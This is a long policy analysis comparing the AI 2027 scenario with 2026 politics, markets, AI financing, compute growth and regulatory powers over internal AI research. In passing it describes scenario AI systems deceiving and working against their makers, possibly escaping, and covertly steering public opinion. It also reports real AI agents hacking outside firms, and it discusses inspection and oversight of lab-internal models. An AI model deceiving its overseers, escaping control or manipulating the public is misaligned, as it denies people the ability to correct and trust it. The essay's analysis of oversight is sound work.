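Bores's defeat is the least typical result but perhaps the most instructive, because his contest was the one most closely tied to AI regulation. The side that wanted regulation lost despite spending almost twice as much, so voters who dislike AI won't necessarily reward the politician who has done most to regulate it. But the industry's victory mobilised safety advocates, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's staff also have more influence than the voters, but they use it to protect their chief executive.

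The industry's political spending has not won it reliable support either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but ended up supporting state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and has said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Politicians in both parties seem to have concluded that the public is hostile to AI, even though hardly anyone voted on that issue alone.

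### Earlier than in the scenario, and aimed at buildings

Before October 2027, public opposition in AI 2027 consists of one march and some bad ratings. By November 2026, real opponents had closed dozens of communities to large data centres, removed officials in Piqua and given Democrats a theme for several of their most important campaigns. AI was less advanced at that point than the scenario assumes, so in that sense the backlash has come early, even though the crowds are much smaller than in the scenario and the Gallup figure is close to zero.

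Congress may also be moving earlier than it does in AI 2027, where it issues subpoenas in October 2027, after the leak. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, was already promising subpoenas on election night in 2026, and joked that technology executives would "need to plant new forests" to supply the paper. Representative Greg Casar called the election an early tremor of a much bigger political earthquake. Democrats take over the committees in January 2027, nine months before the hearings in the scenario.

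Opponents in the local votes of 2026 also want something different from opponents in the scenario. The scenario's backlash follows evidence that an AI system is deceiving the company that built it, and leads directly to a vote on whether to keep using that system. The local votes concern electricity, water and land, and residents who have kept a data centre away have got what they wanted and may lose interest.

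Some of the organisation will remain, however. Conserve Ohio's lawyers and volunteers helped more than a dozen communities draft their measures and are now preparing to do the same across the state. If they collect enough signatures, Ohio will vote on a constitutional ban in 2027, probably in the November election, about a month after the leak in AI 2027.

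## The stock-market boom and what a crash would do to AI development

Investors can stop a data centre by refusing to pay for it, which is much faster than the months voters need. Investors also react to elections. When American share prices fell sharply in November 2026, WLRN's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) listed several causes, including midterm victories for candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction. AI 2027 has no such setback, with share prices rising by 30% in 2026 and the market still booming in August 2027.

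### Share prices in 2026

With less than four weeks of the year left, none of the main American indices was close to a 30% gain. The table uses closing prices from La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026). Its last column shows how much further each index would have to rise by 31 December to reach 30%.

| Index | Close on 4 December | Change in 2026 | Further rise needed to reach +30% |
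|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large companies) | 7,297 | +6.6% | 22% |
| Dow Jones (30 large companies) | 50,761 | +5.6% | 23% |
| Nasdaq Composite (many technology companies) | 24,187 | +4.1% | 25% |
| Russell 2000 (smaller companies) | 2,773 | +11.7% | 16% |

The S&P 500 was well short of the scenario even at its peak. It set a record on 6 October and had fallen 11.6% from there by 20 November, according to UA.News' *Stock markets suffered their biggest drop since 2020* (2026). That puts the record about 14% above where the index started the year.

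In AI 2027, OpenBrain, Nvidia and the companies that make the best use of AI lead the stock market's rise. In reality, AI companies led the market up for much of 2026 and then down. In the week of 16–20 November, Nvidia's shares fell by 22.9%, AMD's by 20.5%, Meta's by 12.6% and Alphabet's by 10.3%, while Microsoft and Amazon each lost about 7.5%. Part of Nvidia's fall was due to the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 12 November amid a scandal. By early December, shares in smaller companies had gained more over the year than the technology-heavy Nasdaq.

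The scenario was more accurate about the value of the leading AI company. It valued OpenBrain at $1 trillion in early 2026, and two real companies have since passed that figure. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a valuation of $1.41 trillion and raised $81 billion, according to Lichtenberg's *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (2026). The shares fell 9% the next day but stayed above the offering price. A private funding round valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026), and the company hopes to list in 2027.

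### The sell-offs of February and November

Investors sold shares in February because they feared AI would work too well, and in November because they feared it wouldn't earn enough.

The first sell-off followed Citrini's story of an economy wrecked by AI layoffs, which appeared on Sunday 22 February. On Monday the Dow fell by more than 800 points, or 1.66%, and software companies were among the hardest hit (Lichtenberg 2026, *The week the AI scare turned real*). Gizmodo's *An AI Thought Experiment on Substack Is Sending The Stock Market Spiraling* also lists the delivery companies DoorDash and Uber, the card companies Visa, Mastercard and American Express, and the investment firms Blackstone and KKR among those hit. Several of these companies also suffer in Citrini's story, where programmers use AI to build dozens of rivals to DoorDash and AI shopping agents avoid card fees.

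Citrini's story wasn't the only cause of the sell-off. Software shares had been falling throughout February, after Anthropic gave its office assistant, Claude Cowork, new abilities. Claudio Irigoyen, an economist at Bank of America, compared the sell-off to a bank run that starts with a false rumour. Investors had been frightened by the idea of AI layoffs across the economy, but later that week they pushed Block's shares up by nearly 14% the day after it announced its own AI layoffs.

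The February scare didn't make it harder to finance AI. In June, Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% to build a data centre for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power to AI companies. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) compares this with a rate of 10% the previous November. The S&P 500 went on to reach its record in October.

In November 2026, investors sold shares in AI companies and their suppliers, which UA.News attributes to high valuations, heavy spending on AI and the prospect of higher American interest rates. The Bank of England had warned in October 2025 that AI companies' share prices looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp fall had grown. By 20 November, world stock markets had lost nearly $9 trillion since their August highs. Citrini's crisis starts differently, with lost salaries. RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute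 To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026) reports that American unemployment was 4.0% in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs overall that month.

How a crash affects AI research depends on its cause. Investors may move their money into AI laboratories if they fear that AI will destroy software companies, but they take money away from the laboratories and from the companies that build their data centres if they doubt that AI will ever pay for itself.

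By 4 December the S&P 500 had recovered to about 7% below its record. Lichtenberg cites a study by the broker E*Trade of the 14 declines since 1983 in which the index closed at least 10% below a record. Five of them became bear markets, meaning falls of 20% or more. Going by that history, a much deeper fall is less likely than a recovery, but not rare.

### The boom as an answer to voters

The White House in AI 2027 points to rising share prices when voters complain about AI. This can reassure only people who own shares or expect to gain from them in some other way. The Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58% of American families owned shares, counting those in retirement accounts. But the richest tenth of households hold roughly nine tenths of the total value.

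A family with $20,000 in shares would gain $6,000 from a 30% rise, less than a month's pay for most programmers. The money would probably be in a retirement account, so a laid-off programmer couldn't easily spend it. The 42% of families who own no shares would gain nothing directly. Young adults, who have turned against AI faster than any other age group, probably benefit least from the boom because they have had the least time to save.

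The midterms are a rough test of whether high share prices help the president's party. Republicans lost Congress four weeks after the S&P 500 set its record. Petrol prices and the Iran war would have hurt them in any case, but high share prices clearly didn't make up for that.

A boom could still help the White House with a smaller group, wealthy shareholders, who donate to campaigns, run companies and have more to lose from slower AI development. They also notice quickly when prices fall. In the University of Michigan's November survey, the people with the largest shareholdings reported that their finances had got worse. But the boom would do little to satisfy angry voters, which supports reading the White House's measures in August 2027 as a way to gain a few months.

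### Who pays for OpenAI's computing power

In the scenario, the stock-market boom also pays for computing power. This part is better supported, because at least one leading AI company spends far more than it earns.

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, roughly 50% more than in the second. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

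Investors cover the difference. Just before these results, OpenAI raised $11 billion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion. The $11 billion is about one quarter's adjusted loss, and the whole round would cover less than two quarters. This comparison is approximate because an operating loss isn't the same as cash spent, and OpenAI had other money. But a company in this position has to keep returning to investors, and they will offer worse terms if they lose confidence.

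Higher sales could reduce this dependence. OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. But on 4 December the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets for the fourth quarter, and technology shares fell again.

Anthropic depends much less than OpenAI on investors to cover its losses. It had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, or about three cents per dollar of revenue. It also raised its $81 billion the day before the worst of the November sell-off. A crash in 2027 could therefore hurt OpenAI badly and leave Anthropic able to keep buying computing power. After such a crash, AI development could continue as the scenario describes if OpenBrain resembled Anthropic, but not if it resembled OpenAI.

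### From share prices to chips

A crash would first make it more expensive for companies to raise money. When a company's shares fall, it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and lenders charge higher interest because they are less confident of being repaid.

This had already started by the autumn. CoreWeave issued bonds in June that yielded 9.675%, and by mid-October their yield had risen to about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The German article *CoreWeave Anleihen* (2026) summarises a Reuters analysis that put the yield on the company's unsecured bonds at about 17.5% in early December. Another German article, *KI-Anleihen* (2026), reports that the best data-centre bonds yielded about 7%, up from less than 5%. Interest already amounted to about a quarter of CoreWeave's revenue.

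Data centres would have become more expensive to finance even if investors had lost no confidence in AI. Even the US government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) says traders were almost certain the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in December.

The higher interest rates matter less than they seem to. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion to buy chips and repays it in equal annual instalments over five years. At 7% it pays $244 million a year, and at 17.5% it pays $316 million. The rate is 2.5 times as high, but the payments are only 30% higher because most of the money repays the original loan. A company with a fixed annual budget would have to buy about 23% less computing power. That would hurt, but it would do far less damage than lenders refusing to lend at any interest rate.

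Some AI companies can still borrow cheaply. In the three months to early December, the large cloud companies paid only about 0.18 percentage points more than very safe borrowers. These companies issued $279 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than half of the total. Even CoreWeave can borrow cheaply when a contract with a stronger company backs the loan. Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for a $4.35 billion loan backed by its contract with Meta, according to *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

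Developers would next delay or cancel data centres, starting with those that had no tenant or a weak one. Delays can make borrowing even more expensive. For example, late power lines have delayed a site near Chicago until 2028, and a credit-rating agency has downgraded the bonds that financed it. A crash would add financial delays to those already caused by shortages of power and equipment.

A stock-market crash in mid-2027 would probably come too late to change the events of AI 2027 by slowing data-center construction. Large data centers take a year or more to build, so most of those opening in 2027 would already be funded. Chip orders are easier to cancel than half-finished buildings, but most of the resulting shortfall in computing power would still come in 2028, after superintelligence has arrived in the scenario's race ending.

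Existing chips would also keep working after their owner went bankrupt. A well-funded leader could buy them or rent them cheaply, so a crash might even increase its computing power. AI 2027 describes a similar transfer by government, in which the White House draws up a plan in August 2027 to take the data centres of OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

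### A crash before and after AI automates research

In the scenario, algorithms and computing power each contribute half of normal progress, so making algorithmic research *m* times as fast makes overall progress (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast. If computing power then stops growing, only the algorithmic half remains, and progress is *m*/2 times as fast as normal.

| Research speed-up (*m*) | Date in AI 2027 | Progress with normal computing growth | Progress with no computing growth | Fall |
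|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before AI help | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.5 | Early 2026 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 40% |
| 3 | January 2027 | 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 10 | June 2027 | 5.5 | 5 | 9% |
| 50 | September 2027 | 25.5 | 25 | 2% |

If a crash stopped growth in computing power for a year and growth then returned to normal, laboratories without AI help would make half a year's progress during that year and need six more months to catch up. With a tenfold research speed-up, they would need only about five weeks. The delay therefore depends on when the crash happens. An early crash would also postpone the speed-up itself, because the models that make it possible would arrive later.

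The real speed-up in AI research is hard to know. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. If that work took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times faster. The actual speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because work that AI leads still takes time.

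Outsiders can't determine how much AI is speeding up AI research. The AI testing organisation METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If the speed-up is still below a factor of 2, a crash that stopped growth in computing power now would cut progress by more than a third.

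A complete stop would take an extraordinary crash, however. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the 2.5-fold pace, all the chips sold so far amount to about five times the latest quarter's sales. If sales stayed at their latest level for a year, they would add another four quarters' worth, and the world's stock would still grow by about 80%.

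Without growth in chip sales, computing power would still go through about 0.9 doublings in a year, compared with 1.3 if sales kept growing. Under the scenario's rule, overall progress without AI help would fall by about a sixth, rather than by the half expected if computing power stopped growing altogether. That would happen only if companies, including the large cloud companies that can still borrow at low rates, stopped buying additional chips.

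### Experiments need chips too

The rule treats algorithms and computing power as separate, but researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms. They test each idea by training small models, so an AI that produces ideas a hundred times faster still has to wait for the tests.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, and 25% for experiments. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times faster than a human. They make algorithmic progress only about 50 times faster, because there aren't enough chips for their experiments.

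Each research speed-up in the story therefore depends on a certain supply of chips. Suppose a crash leaves OpenBrain in June 2027 with half the computing power it would otherwise have, and its supply then stops growing. If experiments didn't need chips, the research speed-up would still be 10, and overall progress would be 5 times normal instead of 5.5. If the speed-up rises with the square root of computing power, it would be about 7, and overall progress would be 3.5 times normal. If it rises in direct proportion to computing power, it would be 5, and overall progress would be 2.5 times normal. The crash could therefore slow overall progress by 9% to 55%, depending on how much experiments need chips.

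Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his remarks in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has already used 10²⁷ operations, ten times that figure, to train its public model of late 2025.

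If algorithms matter that much, the scenario's equal split between algorithms and computing overstates the damage from a crash. If algorithms account for three quarters of normal progress, for example, stopping computing growth would cut progress by 25% before AI automates research, instead of 50%. Once AI makes algorithmic progress ten times faster, the same stop would cut overall progress by only 3%, from 7.75 to 7.5 times the normal rate.

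But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company can train its final model fairly cheaply after spending a great deal on the experiments that showed how to do it. In that case, a shortage of chips would slow the discovery of algorithms, and the simple rule would understate the harm from a crash.

A company short of chips could protect its experiments for a while by putting off large training runs. OpenBrain puts them off in June 2027 even without a crash, because it prefers to keep improving the models it has.

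## What an earlier or stronger backlash would change

A stock-market crash would slow AI research by making chips harder to pay for. A political backlash would slow it only if somebody used a legal or commercial power against work that the public can't see, and few of the powers that voters can influence apply to that work.

Of three possible changes to AI 2027, heavy office layoffs a year before AI automates research would probably cause the most anger and affect research the least. A leak in early 2027 instead of October would give politicians far more time, but weaker evidence to act on. An October backlash twice as strong could well change the committee's vote that month, but it would probably delay superintelligence by only a few months.

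### Powers that reach secret research

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment. It counts only releases to outside customers as deployment, so the British government knows nothing about Agent-3 in May 2027. Many proposed rules for AI also leave out models that a company uses only internally.

| Power | Who holds it | Time before it has an effect | Effect on research inside a company |
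|---|---|---|---|
| Building permits and power connections | Towns, states, utilities | A year or more | Indirect: fewer new chips later |
| Liability for harm | Courts, legislatures | Years | Little until a model harms an outsider |
| Licences for releasing models | Congress and a regulator | Eight months or more for a law, then time to write the rules | None |
| Limits on training and internal use | Congress and a regulator | The same | Direct, if inspectors can get in |
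| Emergency powers | The President | Days or weeks, unless a court objects | Direct |
| Treaty with China | Both governments | Months or years | Direct, if each side can check the other |

Liability works poorly against secret research because nobody outside the company can sue until a model escapes or somebody steals it. The prospect of a huge claim might make a company more careful beforehand, but one that expects superintelligence within months has little reason to fear a lawsuit that would take years.

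The effect of licensing depends on which activities the law treats as dangerous. In June 2026, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November, he wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use too, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Only the November proposal would apply to Agent-4, because OpenBrain uses it internally and doesn't release it.

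*How to pace the US frontier*, from the group that wrote AI 2027, proposes several limits on internal use. One option would require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on published safety research. That leaves 5% for making models more capable, and the group, the AI Futures Project, assumes that the safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5%, for an effective total of about 10%. OpenBrain keeps 82% of its computing power for itself in mid-2027, so the rule would cut its effective research computing roughly eightfold. If the research speed-up is proportional to the square root of computing power, a tenfold speed-up would fall to about 3.5.

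Another option would let companies do AI research only with models they finished training at least nine months earlier. In September 2027, the newest model OpenBrain could use would be a late version of Agent-1, which doubles the speed of research, instead of Agent-4, which multiplies it by 50. The public would also usually have a model before the company could use it for research, the reverse of what happens in the story.

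Anthropic has adopted a much weaker rule for itself, waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. OpenBrain develops three new research models between January and September 2027. Three 14-day waits would delay its work by at most six weeks, and three 90-day waits by at most nine months. The real delay would be shorter because the older model would keep working during each wait.

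Enforcing any of these limits would require inspectors. Readers of the AI Futures Project post pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it if the findings became awkward. States could pass laws giving inspectors a legal right of entry, as bank examiners have, and Congress has so far left them free to do so. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules, and MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* describes the failure of a second attempt.

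The President can act fastest. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could make American companies slow down now, with almost no preparation. One reader objected that no law mentions limits on AI training. The Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry, is meant to make factories produce more, and the reader doubted that courts would let a president use it to make data centres do less. Another reader replied that the government already keeps models it considers dangerous off the market without a specific law. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may obey an order they could defeat in court. But if the first reader is right about the act, a president could use it more easily to give OpenBrain extra chips than to stop its research.

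A treaty with China would remove the strongest argument against slowing down. The AI Futures Project's long-term plan, which would delay superintelligence to 2040 according to Axios' *First look* (2026), puts international coordination before serious domestic rules. In AI 2027, Chinese overtures fail in August 2027. In the slowdown ending, another attempt fails in December because neither government trusts the technical means of checking on the other. The two countries reach a deal only in July 2028, after superintelligence arrives.

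### Office job losses from mid-2026

AI does most of OpenBrain's research by June 2027, and the first change puts heavy office layoffs a year earlier, in June 2026. This is hard to believe given the models available then. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare Agent-1 to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management", which few firms would accept as a replacement for a whole department. Most of the layoffs would have to come from managers betting that better models would arrive. Everything said here about the effects of this change is inference.

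Congress would probably send money first, since it can do so within weeks. Laws about AI itself would take longer. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened company accounting, about eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001. It passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which rewrote the rules for banks, 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. Counting from June 2026, an AI law would pass in February 2027 at the Sarbanes-Oxley pace, just before OpenBrain has Agent-3. At the Dodd-Frank pace, it would pass in April 2028, four months after superintelligence arrives in the race ending.

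A law written in response to layoffs would also tend to focus on layoffs. Voters would want AI out of their workplaces, as Leicht expects, and Congress might tax automation or restrict products like Agent-1-mini. OpenBrain would lose sales but could continue its research, at least until investors lost patience. Local governments would refuse more data centres, but most of those would have opened in 2028 or later.

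Research inside OpenBrain would slow only if the bill also limited the company's internal use of AI. A contested bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and a few senators worried about superintelligence could demand such limits in return for their votes. They could copy wording from Sanders's bill and Amodei's principles. The president would still have to sign the bill, and he would find it much easier to sign one that paid displaced workers and did not affect the race with China.

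### A leak in early 2027

The memo that leaks in October 2027 is about Agent-4, which doesn't exist in January. A whistleblower in January could reveal the safety team's warning that Agent-2 might be able to escape, and the company's decision to keep the model secret. This would be weaker evidence because it shows only what the model could do, while the October memo is evidence that a model is already working against its makers.

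The White House would probably act first, as it does in the story. In February 2027, a staffer gives the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain, and technology industry advisers persuade him to do very little. After a leak, he would have to make that choice in public. If he reacted as he does in October, a joint committee of officials and executives would be in place by about March.

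The committee would probably let OpenBrain keep using Agent-2, which AI 2027 describes as mostly aligned with its makers' wishes. In September, the safety team could take its evidence about Agent-4 straight to the officials, without the need for a second whistleblower. By then, the officials would have had six months to learn what such evidence means.

OpenBrain's staff would also have more influence in January than later in the year. Each researcher still manages a team of AIs then, so a walkout would stop much of the work. By June, removing every human from the company would slow research by only 50%. In the scenario, employee protests save the chief executive's job in October, when most of the staff can no longer contribute to the research.

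Congress would also have a chance to act. Eight months from the end of January is the end of September 2027, before superintelligence arrives in the race ending, whereas eight months from the October leak is June 2028, after it arrives in both endings. But while Congress debated, OpenBrain would make about ten years' worth of algorithmic progress from the start of February to the end of September, if we estimate the speed-up for months where AI 2027 doesn't state one.

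An early leak could also increase secrecy. China steals Agent-2 in February, which would let officials describe any disclosure as helping an enemy. OpenBrain sidelines or fires AI safety sympathisers in May because it fears whistleblowers, and it would probably do so immediately after a leak. The most likely result is closer government supervision and a short pause for tests, with research continuing under tighter security. That change would be modest in February but could be large by September.

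### An October backlash twice as strong

OpenBrain's net approval has little room to double from −35 to −70, because that would require at least 70% of the public to disapprove, even if nobody approved. The share of Americans who name AI as the most important problem could double to 40%, which would make AI nearly as prominent as terrorism was in October 2001, when 46% named it in Gallup's poll.

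Congress can move very quickly in a crisis. It passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. At that speed, a law could just about pass between the October leak and superintelligence in December 2027. However, President George W. Bush wanted the Patriot Act, which was meant to weaken a foreign enemy, whereas the president in AI 2027 thinks that slowing AI development would help one.

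The Oversight Committee could act within days, and its decisions apply directly to internal use. The vote is so close in both endings that a doubled backlash could plausibly turn the race ending into the slowdown ending, provided it frightened undecided officials or executives. This is an inference, but it needs less guesswork than the others because the story attributes the slowdown vote partly to public pressure.

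In the story, that result would decide whether humanity survives, since it survives the slowdown ending and dies in the other. But it would delay superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. To stop for longer, the committee would have to accept losing the lead to DeepCent, which is two months behind, or the President would have to make a deal with China. In October, China's leaders are already calling for a pause, along with European leaders, India, Israel and Russia. A doubled backlash would make the President more willing to talk to China's leaders, but he would still lack a tested way to check China's data centres.

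### How a backlash could backfire

A public backlash gives AI companies a reason to show voters less of what they have built. Some of this is already happening in a milder form. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and OpenAI held back a model in September after it failed internal safety tests. Both decisions probably protected the public, but they widened the gap between what the companies have and what voters can try. A law that applied only to releases would widen it further.

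A government under pressure may also take control of AI without slowing it down. In the slowdown ending that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The plan works partly because the rivals' leaders agree not to sue and get places in the merged project. Fear of Chinese spies also encourages government control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a congressional commission that has already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

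A public that demands government control may therefore get a faster project with fewer people watching it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, similarly objects that Amodei's plan covers how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could switch it off (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). The AI Futures Project accepts that rules based on judgements of risk would let a malicious government punish one company. It thinks limits on computing power are safer in this respect because they apply to all frontier companies equally.

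In AI 2027, payments to displaced workers don't stop the public from turning against AI, but they could still make demands for regulation less urgent. By May 2028, both parties are promising a basic income while the race continues. OpenBrain has also released a small superhuman model by then, with secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI.

A slowdown would give foreign rivals time to catch up, but how much is uncertain. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent has caught up by December 2027, and OpenBrain regains its lead only because it has five times as much computing power. Outside the scenario, Amodei thinks the best American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model used up an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they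 copy and steal American models and would have less to take. This helps only while China is behind.

McGuire warned in his CFR essay that the longer Congress puts off serious policy, the more likely it is to respond to a crisis with hasty rules that protect nobody and still damage American companies. A sudden backlash in October 2027 fits that warning better than early layoffs or an early leak would.

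### Government and company responses in 2026

Real events in 2026 resemble the early leak more than the early layoffs. AI agents from several companies hacked into other firms, while unemployment was still low. On 29 September, Trump met technology executives at the White House, and six of them signed an accord that he compared to a constitution. The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

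On paper, the one-page accord covers work inside the laboratories. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that each company promised to monitor its models during training as well as deployment, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee make sure problems get fixed. But the accord has no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply. Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

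Public opinion seems to have influenced how the White House presented the accord more than what it contained. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears, while Basu calls the accord a response to the safety failures. Trump promised that day not to "stifle" AI. He made a more concrete offer to opponents of data centres, saying companies would help pay for local schools and teachers. Five weeks later, voters restricted data centres almost everywhere they had the chance. The offer evidently hadn't calmed them, though few could have seen any money by then.

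The companies went further on their own. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for a time in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). Anthropic moved the main training of its next model from November to January. These decisions affected internal research, which the public in the scenario affects only once, through the committee. But Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one.

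On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limit would rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether humans can still monitor what the models do. The companies would track progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants common standards so that a cautious company doesn't lose ground to its rivals.

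It has reason to worry about this, since Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Altman and Brockman's proposal doesn't solve the problem yet. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, it leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. Competitors that agree to slow down together may also face antitrust trouble, and *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises them on how to reduce that risk.

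Voters probably played a small part in OpenAI's proposal. It came four weeks after the midterms, and *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that the new Democratic Congress is likely to scrutinise AI companies more closely. But OpenAI had paused its training in September, before anybody voted, and its stated reasons concern monitoring and competition. People in its own industry were already pressing for action in July, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to prepare to slow down automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP.

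Voters have had even less influence on the US–China talks. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, said they needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included this. Nothing announced so far would limit AI research. IFP wants the two governments to use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, which is the part missing in December 2027 of the scenario's slowdown ending.

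### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in April 1979, according to CBS News polls. In May, about 65,000 people marched in Washington, more than six times the crowd in AI 2027. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, and President Carter's inquiry took seven months to report.

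The backlash was much more effective at stopping new projects than existing ones. The commission didn't approve construction of another reactor until 2012. But utilities finished many of the reactors they had already started, and the number in operation rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The electricity they produced more than doubled, from about 255 billion to 577 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

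The Three Mile Island accident probably gets too much credit for the long halt in reactor construction. Orders for reactors had collapsed after 1973 as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. The accident made reactors, which already looked like a bad investment, even harder to defend. In the scenario's 2027, AI companies have booming sales, so market conditions would add less to the effect of a backlash.

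The same pattern in AI would leave OpenBrain with all the data centres it needs in 2027 and a shortage several years later. But regulators had far more power over reactors than they have over AI. Every plant needed a licence to run, and nobody could build one in secret. A government that licensed training and internal use could stop AI research more abruptly than these figures suggest. It would also have far less time to act than nuclear regulators had, because AI systems would be helping to design better ones while it deliberated.

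### Voting in areas hit by Chinese imports

Competition from Chinese imports is the closest recent example of large job losses that voters could blame on an identifiable cause. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi, 2020) compares American elections between 2000 and 2016 in places that made more or fewer of the goods China began to export. Imports might also rise because American factories were failing, so the paper uses China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the effect of Chinese competition.

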